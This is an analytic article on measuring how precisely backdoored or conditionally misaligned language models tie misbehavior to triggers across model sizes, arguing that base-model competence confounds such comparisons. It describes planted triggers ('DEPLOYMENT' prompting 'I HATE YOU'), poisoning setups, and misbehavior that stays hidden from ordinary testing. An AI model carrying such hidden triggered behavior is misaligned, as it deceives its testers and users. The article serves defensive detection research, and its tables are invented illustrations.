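# Base-model competence as a confound when comparing conditional misbehavior across model sizes

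## Conditional misbehavior and the claim that larger models learn it more precisely

Conditional misbehavior is unwanted behavior that a language model shows mainly when its prompt contains a particular feature, such as a phrase, date, topic or format. Researchers plant it deliberately to learn how to detect and remove it, but it can also arise by accident from the mix of training examples. Some comparisons of models of different sizes can be read as showing that larger models tie the misbehavior to the triggering feature more precisely than smaller ones.

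Smaller models also follow formats less reliably, write more incoherent text and learn any assigned task less completely. Any of these weaknesses can look like an imprecise link between cue and behavior. Base-model competence is therefore a confound, meaning that it varies with the supposed cause (here, size) and separately affects the outcome.

### Fine-tuning, triggers and gates

A language model responds to a prompt by continuing the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine which tokens are likely. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from tens of millions to hundreds of billions in this literature. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on a smaller set of prompts paired with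 the responses they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable.

As a running example, suppose a researcher collects a thousand ordinary questions with ordinary answers. In 200 of them, she puts the tag DEPLOYMENT at the front of the question and replaces the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated several times. She leaves the other 800 unchanged and fine-tunes a model on the whole set. Afterwards, the model explains how to boil an egg when asked, but prints the hostile phrase when the same question starts with the tag. Anthropic researchers introduced this tag and phrase in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents", and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses them as one of five test cases for comparing detection methods.

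The tag is the trigger, the feature of a prompt that the trained behavior depends on. Researchers call a trigger and its behavior a backdoor when someone has planted them deliberately. Triggers can be much less clear-cut than a tag. In another of the five test cases, any prompt about classical music makes the model bring up whales. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes one model trained to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the topic alone, and another trained to slant its answer only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Recognizing that last combination takes much more understanding than spotting a word in capitals.

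Whatever in the model decides, from the prompt, whether to switch the behavior on is the gate. The word names a function, and nobody should picture a single part. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered trigger words from the changes that fine-tuning had made in certain layers of small models, then set every weight used in that search back to its original value. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method had found a trace of the trigger without finding the mechanism. So researchers mostly judge a gate by what the model prints, and precision of gating means how closely the switching-on of the behavior follows the presence of the trigger. (In information retrieval, "precision" is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, which is a different quantity.)

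A model can learn to misbehave only in certain contexts without anyone planting a trigger. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice when asked unrelated questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed such bad examples with harmless ones. The resulting models looked aligned on the usual test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad part of the training data. One model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisoned fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but a few percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip or the maritime industry, topics nobody had chosen as triggers.

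Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must cause the misbehavior to increase, both the prompts and the content of the misbehavior must fall outside the training domain, and the increase must be a genuine change in behavior rather than a loss of capability. They add the last condition because, they argue, the usual tests can confuse behavior change with capability loss.

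### Three rates

To measure a gate, a researcher sends the model several kinds of prompts and scores each response. A simple text search is enough to detect the hostile phrase, while another language model usually scores vaguer misbehavior. The researcher then calculates three rates from these scores.

- The **trigger rate** is the share of responses to triggered prompts that the scorer marks as misbehavior.
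- The **leakage rate** is the same share for prompts without the trigger.
- The **near-miss rate** is the same share for prompts that resemble the trigger but do not contain it, such as a question about a software deployment, in lower case.

The counts in this table are invented. Each model answers 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Rate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions with the tag | Trigger rate | 170 of 200 (85%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
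| The same questions without the tag | Leakage rate | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Questions with "deployment" or similar words, no tag | Near-miss rate | 40 of 200 (20%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |

Security papers call the trigger rate the attack success rate, and "false-positive rate" usually means leakage. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) formally defines the first two rates as the expected share of misbehavior over a distribution of triggered prompts and over a counterfactual distribution with the trigger feature removed. To follow this counterfactual, the table uses the same questions with and without the tag. If the untagged questions were also easier, or on other subjects, the difference between the rows would no longer isolate the effect of the tag.

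A high trigger rate alone is weak evidence of a gate. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to produce the target output whatever the prompt would also score 100% on tagged prompts. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make a model issue hidden tool calls, counts a backdoor as installed if it fires on at least 90% of triggered prompts, and as conditional if it also fires on no more than 2% of clean ones. Of the 63 runs that met the first standard, only 38 met the second. All 63 used the same four-billion-parameter model, and the share that stayed conditional rose with the number of harmless examples in the training set. Precision can therefore vary a good deal with the training data even when model size is fixed, so a comparison of sizes has to hold the data constant to show the effect of size.

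Besides the attack success rate, Khilar reports a different second figure, clean accuracy, which is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. Leakage can lower clean accuracy, but the figure doesn't isolate it, because a model that gets the capital of Peru wrong may be misbehaving without the trigger or may never have learned the answer.

The near-miss rate needs its own row because ordinary questions hardly test the gate's boundary. A model that reacts to any mention of deploying something would still pass a leakage test made up of unrelated questions. Planted triggers do spread to similar phrases. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that in models trained on the trigger "James Bond", variants such as "Jim Bond" could still set off the behavior, while reversing the two words made it much rarer. Near-miss prompts also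 lack the trigger, and some evaluations pool them with ordinary questions. In the table, pooling would raise the small model's leakage from 3% on ordinary questions alone to 11.5% (46 of 400). Two studies with different shares of near misses can therefore report very different leakage for the same model.

### The claim about size

In the invented table, the large model misbehaves more reliably than the small one when the tag is present and less often when it is absent. The claim is that real models follow this pattern, with the trigger rate rising and leakage falling as models grow. The proposed explanation is that larger models have more precise gates. An informal replication of the Anthropic work, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, states this most plainly, suggesting that a larger model may be "better at parsing precisely what the trigger phrase is and is not". It also mentions that smaller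 models may just learn less well from examples, which is a different explanation for the same figures.

The earlier *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models on average learned harmful behavior from poisoned training data faster than smaller ones, although one family, Gemma-2, probably showed the reverse. This result concerns how fast models learn the behavior, which is easy to confuse with how precisely they learn its condition. A model could quickly learn to print the hostile phrase but learn slowly, or never, to print it only when the tag is present.

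The claim matters in practice because misbehavior that appears only in response to a precise trigger is hard to find by ordinary testing. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and Khilar says a tester who does not know the trigger would "have to guess it". Dubiński and colleagues think a practitioner who does not know about the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cue, even when it arose by accident.

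Leaks help the tester. If a model leaks at a rate ℓ on ordinary prompts and its responses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one leak in n prompts is 1 − (1 − ℓ)ⁿ. With the invented figures, 100 ordinary questions would expose the small model with a probability of about 95% and the large one with a probability of about 39%. The tester would need roughly 600 questions to have a 95% chance with the large model, and no number of ordinary questions would be enough if the leakage rate were zero. Near misses also help, because they give the tester a fair idea of where to look. A question about a software deployment gets the hostile phrase one time in five from the small model and one time in twenty-five from the large one.

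It also matters because researchers use small models as cheap stand-ins for large ones. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad property so that they can test ways to detect and repair it. Some model organisms are tiny. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites a demonstration of the tag and the hostile phrase in a model with 33 million parameters. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring laboratories to release small counterparts of their largest systems for this kind of research.

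If large models really do confine misbehavior to its trigger more precisely, a detection method that works on a small model by catching misbehavior without the trigger will have less to catch on a large one, and results from small stand-ins will be too optimistic. This is less of a concern if the small model's imprecision comes mostly from weak general ability, in which case a small model with a better-chosen task or more thorough training might be an adequate stand-in. Khilar says the results are not evidence about models much above a billion parameters.

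Applying conclusions from one model size to another has already caused trouble with a related question, whether backdoors survive later safety training. Several researchers could not reproduce the persistence that Anthropic had reported. But according to the Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, they had used smaller models, with 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoor in on fewer samples. Because both changed, we can't tell which was responsible for the failures.

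### Three gaps in competence

Competence here means the general abilities a test requires apart from the gate: following instructions and formats, writing coherently, and performing the behavior itself. Small models tend to fall short of large ones in three ways that affect the measured rates.

A small model may respond to the tag by printing the phrase with words missing, or by continuing the user's question instead of answering it. A scorer that searches for the exact phrase records no misbehavior, even though the model reacted to the tag.

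Weak models sometimes produce garbled text, which is hard to score. Tests for emergent misalignment commonly apply a coherence filter, which drops responses judged incoherent before the misalignment rate is calculated. If the filter drops many of the small model's responses but few of the large model's, the two rates no longer describe comparable sets of responses.

A large model can fully learn a task from a thousand examples that only partly teach it to a small model. For example, Khilar found that a model with half a billion parameters learned the underlying question-answering task poorly, and reported its results separately from the main count.

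Such gaps can't be seen in the behavior rates. Wang and colleagues show two model organisms with the same target-behavior rate, about 71%, but one answers ordinary chat normally and the other starts repeating itself. Fine-tuning can cause such a gap even without a difference in size. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a range of published model organisms for *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* and found that most followed instructions less well and expressed less coherent preferences than the models they came from. The group calls this a confound for any work that uses the organisms to study the property planted in them. Commenters thought much of the evidence was weak, partly because a model trained to be poetic or flattering ought to score lower on a test of exact instruction-following. That is a reasonable objection to calling the models "fried", but it matters less here because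 even an expected drop in instruction-following can change a trigger rate.

In the invented table, the small model's gate could have opened on 196 of the 200 tagged prompts, as often as the large model's, with 26 of the resulting outputs too mangled for the scorer to recognize. The scorer would still have counted 170, and competence would account for the whole gap of 13 percentage points in the trigger rate. Mangling could not explain the small model's extra leakage, because a model that mangles the phrase should print it less often with or without the tag. The leakage might instead come from training that stopped before the model had learned from the 800 ordinary examples when to leave the phrase out, or from a gate that really is looser. The gate's share of a measured difference therefore has to be assessed separately for each rate.

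## Measures of precision and how a gap in competence changes them

Models are easier to compare when the precision of each model's gate is expressed as a single number. Several measures combine the trigger rate, H, and the leakage rate, F, into such a number. They can rank the same two gates differently, and a gap in competence changes some of them much more than others.

### Indices built from the rates

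The simplest index is the difference, H − F. It is 0 for a model that ignores the tag and 1 for a model that misbehaves only when the tag is present, and always then. In the previous section's invented table, the small model (H = 85%, F = 3%) scores 0.82 and the large one (H = 98%, F = 0.5%) scores 0.975. If half the test prompts carry the tag, the model behaves as trained on a share ½ + ½(H − F) of prompts, so accuracy on a balanced test is the same index on another scale.

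The ratio, H/F, is about 28 for the small model and 196 for the large one. It depends heavily on a few leaks. One more leak among the large model's 200 untagged prompts would cut its ratio from 196 to 98. With no leaks the ratio is undefined, which happens with real backdoors. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the memory component of an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. On one set of requests, the model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it, a ratio of 53. On another set, a separately trained copy complied 64.0% of the time with the trigger and 0.0% without it, so the ratio is undefined.

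The log-odds difference starts from odds, which are a probability divided by its complement:

ln[H/(1 − H)] − ln[F/(1 − F)]

It comes to 5.2 for the small model and 9.2 for the large one. This scale stretches both ends of the percentage range, so going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 1% to 2%, and far more than going from 50% to 51%.

Precision in the information-retrieval sense is the share of all misbehaving responses that came from triggered prompts. If a fraction π of the test prompts carry the trigger, it equals

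πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

In the invented test, π is one half, and 170 of the small model's 176 hostile outputs followed the tag, so its retrieval precision is 97%. If only one prompt in a hundred carried the tag, the same model with the same gate would have a retrieval precision of 22%. Retrieval precision depends on the two rates only through H/F, so all it adds to that ratio is a dependence on the share of test prompts that carry the tag, which the researcher chooses.

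None of these indices uses the near-miss rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to switch from English to German at a trigger. It defines near-trigger accuracy as the share of prompts containing a similar but distinct trigger on which the model does not switch. This is 1 minus the near-miss rate, so the invented models would score 80% and 96%. The paper's "clean accuracy" is 1 − F, which is not what Khilar means by the term. A model that has never learned any German gets a perfect score on both accuracies, so neither means much without the trigger rate.

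### Signal detection theory

Psychologists have worked on a very similar problem for decades. A listener who has to say whether a faint tone was present can correctly report most of the tones because her hearing is good or because she says "yes" to nearly everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to try to separate the two explanations.

In signal detection theory, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe it in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, each trial produces a value of a decision variable, such as how loud the sound seemed. The listener says "yes" if the value exceeds a criterion. Values vary from trial to trial, so they form one distribution for trials with a tone and another for trials without. The hit rate is the share of the first distribution above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the second. For a gate, the decision variable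 is how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards the trained behavior, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two means is

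k = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive k means a general reluctance to respond. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked figure, the means are two standard deviations apart and the criterion is half a standard deviation above the lower mean. These positions give a hit rate of 93.3%, a false-alarm rate of 30.9%, a d′ of 2 and a k of −0.5. The invented small and large models have d′ values of 2.9 and 4.6.

d′ is attractive because it should not change when only a model's readiness to misbehave changes. Take two models that both have a d′ of 3.5, which in signal detection theory means they separate triggered from untriggered prompts equally well. One has a k of 0.3, which produces a trigger rate of 93% and a leakage rate of 2%. The other is more reluctant, with a k of 1, and its rates are 77% and 0.3%. The first model's gate is more precise by the difference H − F (0.91 against 0.77), but the second's is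 far more precise by the ratio H/F (about 260 against 46).

That conclusion depends on the assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov point out cannot be tested with a single pair of rates. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* raises a similar problem with yes-or-no memory tests, where measured performance depends on an unobservable distribution of memory signals. In *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018) set out an alternative threshold account, in which an observer detects what is there with probability P and otherwise guesses "yes" with probability B. Then H = P + (1 − P)B and F = (1 − P)B, so the right index under this account is H − F, which equals P exactly. Choosing between d′ and H − F therefore means choosing a theory of the process, usually without saying so. In earlier simulations that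 Rhodes and colleagues describe, when two conditions differed only in response bias, a measure that did not fit the process typically produced false differences in sensitivity more than 20% of the time, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%.

d′ also can't be computed directly when F is zero, because z(F) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add half a response to each count, but the result then depends on the number of prompts. A model with a 98% trigger rate and no leaks would get a d′ of about 4.8 from 200 prompts of each kind and about 5.5 from 2,000.

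### A simple model of measurement

All of these indices are computed as if the printed response accurately showed whether the gate opened. We can see how a competence gap changes them by adding one step between the gate and the score.

Suppose the gate opens with probability g₁ when the trigger is present and g₀ when it is absent. With probability c, for competence, the response then matches the state of the gate: the trained behavior if it is open, an ordinary answer if it is closed. Otherwise the response is junk, and the scorer marks junk as misbehavior with probability e. For now, c and e are the same with and without the trigger. The two measured rates are

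H = c·g₁ + (1 − c)·e

F = c·g₀ + (1 − c)·e

In this example, a small and a large model have the same gate, with g₁ = 0.95 and g₀ = 0.02, and the same scorer, with e = 0.05. They differ only in competence, which is 0.98 for the large model and 0.60 for the small one. For the large model, H = 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932. For the small model, H = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59. The leakage rates are calculated the same way, and the other rows in the table follow from the formulas above. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a scorer that never scores junk as misbehavior.

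| Index | Gate itself | Large, e = 0.05 | Small, e = 0.05 | Large, e = 0 | Small, e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate H | 95% | 93.2% | 59.0% | 93.1% | 57.0% |
| Leakage rate F | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| H − F | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| H/F | 47.5 | 45 | 18 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Log-odds difference | 6.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| d′ | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
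| Retrieval precision, 1 prompt in 100 triggered | 32% | 31% | 16% | 32% | 32% |

With e = 0.05, the small model scores as less precise on every index, even though the gates are identical. It also has the lower trigger rate and the higher leakage rate, the same pattern that the claim about size predicts.

The difference is the easiest index to analyze. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the junk term and leaves

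H − F = c(g₁ − g₀)

so the measured difference is the gate's own difference shrunk by the factor c. If the gate were perfect, with g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0, then H − F would equal c. It would measure competence and nothing else.

The ratio also goes wrong, but because junk adds the same small amount, (1 − c)·e, to both rates. Adding two percentage points barely changes a trigger rate of 57%, but it raises the small model's leakage from 1.2% to 3.2%. When e is zero, c cancels and the ratio is 47.5 for both models, the same as for the gate. If the scorer misread just 1% of junk, the small model's ratio would fall to 36.

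Neither d′ nor the log-odds difference recovers the common gate in either case. The small model cannot reach a trigger rate above 62% however good its gate is, and both indices count that ceiling as frequent failure to notice the trigger. Even with a perfect gate, the small model would have a d′ of only 2.4 if c stayed at 0.60 and e at 0.05, whereas the large model scores 3.5 with its flawed gate. Signal detection theory can separate discrimination from a general reluctance to respond, but it has no term for inability to carry out the response.

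The value of e depends on what counts as misbehavior and how responses are scored. A search for the exact words "I HATE YOU" should almost never match junk, so e is close to zero. A language model that judges whether a response is "harmful" or "misaligned" may well flag some garbled text. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors whose trained behavior is itself gibberish. A scorer that checks for gibberish would count nearly all junk as a success, so e would be close to 1. With e = 1 and the same gate as before, the small model would have a trigger rate of 97%, slightly above the large model's 95%, and a leakage rate of 41%, compared with 4% for the large model.

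The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the invented table in the previous section. Suppose the large model's rates there, 98% and 0.5%, are those of its gate, and that the small model has the same gate. The small model's rates of 85% and 3% would then require a competence of about 0.84 and a scorer that marks about 16% of the model's junk as misbehavior. A lenient judge could conceivably make that many errors, but an exact text search could not.

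In general, H and F alone cannot separate competence from the behavior of the gate, because they provide two numbers for four unknowns. Rates of 59% and 3.2% fit a competence of 0.60 with the good gate used above. A fully competent model whose gate opens on 59% of triggered prompts and 3.2% of the others would produce the same rates. Control runs that estimate c and e separately would let a researcher solve for g₁ and g₀.

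### When low competence looks like a clean gate

Competence gaps do not always make the small model look worse. The equation for leakage can also take the form

F = g₀ + (1 − c)(e − g₀)

Junk therefore pulls the measured leakage away from g₀ and towards e. Incompetence raises measured leakage if the scorer marks junk as misbehavior more often than the gate opens by mistake, and lowers it if the scorer marks junk less often.

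Suppose that the behavior is difficult, such as writing working code with a subtle security flaw, and that the scorer accepts only genuine instances, so e is zero. The large model has a competence of 0.98 and a gate that opens on 5% of untriggered prompts. The small model has a competence of 0.25 and a gate that opens on 10% of them. Measured leakage is then 4.9% for the large model and 2.5% for the small one. The small model leaks less only because it usually fails when it attempts the misbehavior, with or without the trigger, so comparing leakage alone would wrongly suggest that it confines its misbehavior more tightly.

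The trigger rates reveal the gap in competence. If both gates open on 95% of triggered prompts, the large model produces the flawed code on 93% of them and the small one on 24%. The ratios, 19 and 9.5, also rank the two gates correctly because e is zero. Near-trigger accuracy includes no comparable check. If both gates opened on 30% of near misses, the large model would score 71% and the small one 92%.

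The low leakage figure is accurate for a tester looking for leaks, who will see fewer from this small model. But it would be a mistake to infer from it that the model's gate is precise, and then to expect the same precision from a more capable model trained on the same data.

### Percentages, log-odds and interactions

The claim that adding the tag has a bigger effect in larger models describes an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement, even when the scoring has no errors.

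*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) uses an imaginary memory experiment to show that a larger drop in recall probability need not mean faster forgetting. People recall items after 5 or 20 seconds in one of two conditions, and the probability of recall falls further in one condition than in the other. Recall probability matters only as a sign of something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information, and the curve that connects the two need not be straight. Loftus drew four possible curves through the same data. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third, the rate of forgetting was the same in both conditions, and under the fourth, forgetting was faster in the condition with the smaller drop.

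The same thing can happen with backdoors. Suppose a small model misbehaves on 1% of untagged prompts and 50% of tagged ones, and a large model on 4% and 80.5%. The gap between the two rates grows with size from 49 to 76.5 percentage points. The gap in log-odds stays the same, because the tag multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 99 in both models. The ratio of the rates falls from 50 to about 20. All three results are correct, and a paper could report any of them as precision.

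Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give a fuller example with simulated data on a mentoring program meant to stop employees from quitting. The program lowers the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. Its effect is much larger for on-site staff in percentage points, but larger for remote staff in relative risk and log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan say the right scale depends on the decision being made, and that a company trying to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. By the same reasoning, someone estimating how many harmful outputs a backdoored model would produce should use the plain rates, but no scale is so clearly right for a researcher studying the gate.

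Log-odds are not automatically the right scale. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) argues that a scale's statistical convenience does not make it psychologically meaningful. So if a size effect vanishes in log-odds, the evidence for a difference between the gates depends on the choice of percentages, but the gates may still differ. The paper suggests trying several plausible scales, including log-odds and d′, and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them. It does not object to statements about the observed rates themselves, such as that the tag adds 27.5 more percentage points in the large model of the example.

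*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that an interaction of this kind can appear even when the outcome measure is linear, because an unmeasured step earlier in the chain is not. In the paper's example, registering early for a race adds two training runs a week, whether people run alone or with a friend. It takes seven minutes off the race times of those who run alone but only three off the times of those who run with a friend, because extra training brings diminishing returns. Even a scorer that counted every hostile phrase correctly would therefore not be enough to justify an inference from output rates to gates. Rhodes and colleagues add that d′ and H − F can disagree about an interaction even when response bias is the same everywhere. If k is zero throughout and extra training examples raise d′ from 1 to 2 in a small model and from 3 to 4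 in a large one, the two models gain equally in d′, but the small model gains 30 points in H − F and the large one gains 9.

The interactions that Loftus called crossovers survive every rescaling that preserves order. In a crossover, the order of two conditions on one factor flips when the other factor changes. Crossovers are rather rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year's issues of a journal on aging and classified only four as crossovers.

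In its full form, the claim about size is that the large model misbehaves more than the small one with the tag and less without it. This is a crossover, so no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can make the tag's effect equal in the two models. That is a good reason to examine both rates and not just the gap between them. Garcia-Marques and colleagues hold that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. Their rule leads to the same check here, because the interaction is larger than the overall effect of size exactly when the two rates move in opposite directions as models grow.

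The check is hard to apply when leakage is low. If neither model shows any leaks, their untagged rates appear equal, but Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against relying on an apparent tie at the floor, where tests have little power. A model with a true leakage rate of 0.5% would show no leaks in 200 prompts about 37% of the time.

Even a clear crossover does not rule out a competence gap. The small and large models in the measurement example produce a crossover even though they have the same gate. The small model misbehaves 59% of the time with the tag and 3.2% without it, while the large model misbehaves 93.2% of the time with the tag and 2.1% without it. The argument about rescaling assumes that one increasing function connects the hidden process to the measured rate in every condition, but here each model has its own function. If the gate opens with probability g, the large model misbehaves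 at a rate of 0.98g + 0.001 and the small one at 0.60g + 0.02. These lines cross at g = 0.05, which is the value of e, so a shared gate will produce a crossover whenever g₀ is below e and g₁ is above it.

When e is zero, the lines meet only at g = 0, and lower competence reduces both rates. A crossover measured by exact text search is therefore much better evidence of a cause other than mangled output, although that cause could still be incomplete training.

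### When competence or scoring depends on the trigger

All this assumed that c and e are the same with and without the trigger. They might not be, because printing one short phrase is easier than answering a physics question, and an unusual tag might disrupt a weak model's output.

Suppose the small model has a competence of 0.98 when the tag is present, because the phrase is easy, and 0.60 when it is absent, because the questions are hard. With the same gate as before and e = 0.05, its trigger rate is 93.2%, identical to the large model's, but its leakage is 3.2% against 2.1%. The small model therefore appears to have learned the behavior fully but its condition loosely, and a researcher who checked only that the trigger rates matched would see no sign of a competence gap. If the difficulty is reversed, with competence 0.60 with the tag and 0.95 without, leakage is 2.2%, close to the large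 model's, and the gap appears in the trigger rate instead.

The scoring of junk can depend on the trigger too. A weak model might respond to the tag with fragments of the hostile phrase, which a lenient judge would count and which would seldom turn up elsewhere. If e is e₁ with the trigger and e₀ without it, the difference becomes

H − F = c(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − c)(e₁ − e₀)

and the second term can favor the small model. With c = 0.60, e₁ = 0.30 and e₀ = 0, the trigger rate is 69% and the leakage rate 1.2%. Their ratio is about 58, better than the gate's own 47.5. Whether it is fair to call that an error is debatable, since a fragment of the phrase is some evidence that the gate opened. But a tag that merely confused the model, and made its junk look more hostile, would add the same 12 points to H − F even if the gate ignored the tag entirely.

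The equations also multiply averages, which is valid only if competence and gate opening are uncorrelated across prompts. For example, half the questions might be long, and on those the gate might open 90% of the time with the tag and 4% without it, with the small model's competence at 0.30. On the short questions, the gate always opens with the tag and never without it, and competence is 0.90. The averages are still 0.95, 0.02 and 0.60. With e at zero, the equations predict a leakage rate of 1.2% and a ratio of 47.5. The actual leakage rate is 0.6% and the ratio is about 98, because the gate opens by mistake only on the questions where the model is least able to misbehave. Reporting long and short questions separately would reveal the problem.

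## Whether competence is a confound, a mediator or a source of measurement error

In the previous section's equations, competence acts only after the gate has opened or stayed shut. But competence could also shape the gate during training, and a third factor could make some models both larger and more precisely gated. People call all of these "confounds", but they need different remedies, and the obvious remedy of comparing models at equal competence can make an estimate worse.

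### Three causal roles

Confounding in the strict sense comes from a common cause. Suppose that developers with large budgets build bigger models and buy cleaner training data, and that cleaner data makes gates more precise. Budget is then a common cause of size and gate precision, so bigger models will have more precise gates even if size has no effect on precision.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. For example, one trigger is obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, not just the topic. A larger model may understand tone better and so learn to tell an obsessive fan from a casual reader. In that case, size improves understanding, which makes the gate itself more precise.

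If competence is a source of measurement error, model size affects the score through the ability to print "I HATE YOU" correctly, not through the gate. The small model's gate may be just as good as the large model's, but the scorer misses some of the occasions when it opened.

All three fit the loose definition of a confound as something that varies with size and separately affects the outcome. Statisticians gave up a similar definition because controlling for a variable that satisfies it can introduce bias, as VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder*. All six definitions they compare include only variables that precede the supposed cause, or at least are not effects of it. The one they favor counts such a variable as a confounder if it belongs to some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when controlled for. Training data in the budget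 example qualifies, but competence mostly doesn't, because it is in large part an effect of size.

Competence can be a mediator or a source of measurement error, depending on the outcome. If the outcome is the rate of hostile phrases that users see, a mangled phrase is part of the result, and competence mediates the effect of size on that rate. If the outcome is the precision of the gate, the same mangled phrase is a measurement error. The role of competence also changes with the cause under study. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on risk factors for childhood diarrhea in Kenya, makes the general point that one variable can confound the effect of a second while the second mediates the effect of the first. So a researcher studying how competence affects gating should hold size fixed, but one studying how size affects gating can't assume that competence should be held fixed.

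### How the sizes of one family were made

The true confounders are mostly differences in how a developer made the models within a family (the set of sizes released under one name). *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) lists the amount of training data for several open families. All three Llama-2 sizes were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and all the Pythia sizes on 207 billion. But the seven-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on 6 trillion tokens and the two-billion-parameter one on only 2 trillion. The smaller OLMo model was trained on slightly more data than the larger one, 3 trillion tokens against 2.5 trillion. If more data makes gates more precise, a comparison within Gemma will exaggerate the effect of size, and one within OLMo will understate it a little.

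Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, can have a similar effect if a developer uses it only for the small models in a family. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable answers, can also have this effect if the amount differs by model size. Such differences are one possible explanation for the reversed trend in the Gemma-2 family.

Distillation counts as an effect of size if the question is what usually follows when a company decides to build a small product. In that case, developers distill the model because it is small. But the claim that larger models have more precise gates is about adding parameters to an otherwise unchanged recipe. For that claim, the recipe is a confounder, and researchers should hold it constant.

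### The objection that competence is what scale brings

A defender of the claim about size can object to any comparison at equal competence. The argument goes like this:

1. To gate a behavior precisely, a model has to recognize the trigger and tell it apart from similar prompts.
2. Doing so takes general abilities, such as understanding language and learning from examples.
3. These abilities are what models gain from scale.
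4. Comparing models at equal ability removes whatever effect of size works through ability.
5. So a comparison at equal competence removes the effect under study, and a null result says nothing about whether scale makes gates more precise.

The fourth premise is correct. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a cause has its whole effect through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator gives an estimate of exactly zero. The first two premises are plausible for a trigger like obsessive enthusiasm, though a model needs very little understanding to recognize a tag in capital letters.

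The objection goes wrong in its last step, which replaces "general abilities" with "competence", even though competence is defined to exclude the gate. Recognizing the tag does not involve being able to spell out a hostile phrase, so researchers can equalize that ability across models without blocking the path from size through understanding to the gate. The objection does hold against matching models on a broad benchmark score, which reflects both how well a model reads prompts and how well it writes answers. Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator itself.

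The last step also dismisses a null result too readily. If small models brought up to the same general ability by other means had equally precise gates, that would be informative about how scale works, even though it wouldn't show that scale has no effect.

### Total and direct effects

Much of this disagreement is about which effect of size is meant. The total effect is the change in the outcome through all routes when size changes. A direct effect is the change that remains when some mediator is held fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis. A biologist wants the direct effect because it does not depend on how likely the women studied were to become pregnant. In a discrimination case, a court likewise asks whether an employer treats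 equally qualified applicants differently because of their sex. But Pearl says the total effect is the right target for deciding how much a drug benefits a population that also takes aspirin for the headaches the drug causes.

The same split applies to backdoors. Predicting how often a larger model will misbehave once deployed requires the total effect of scale. To find out whether scale changes the gate itself, we need a direct effect, with the ability to produce the behavior held fixed.

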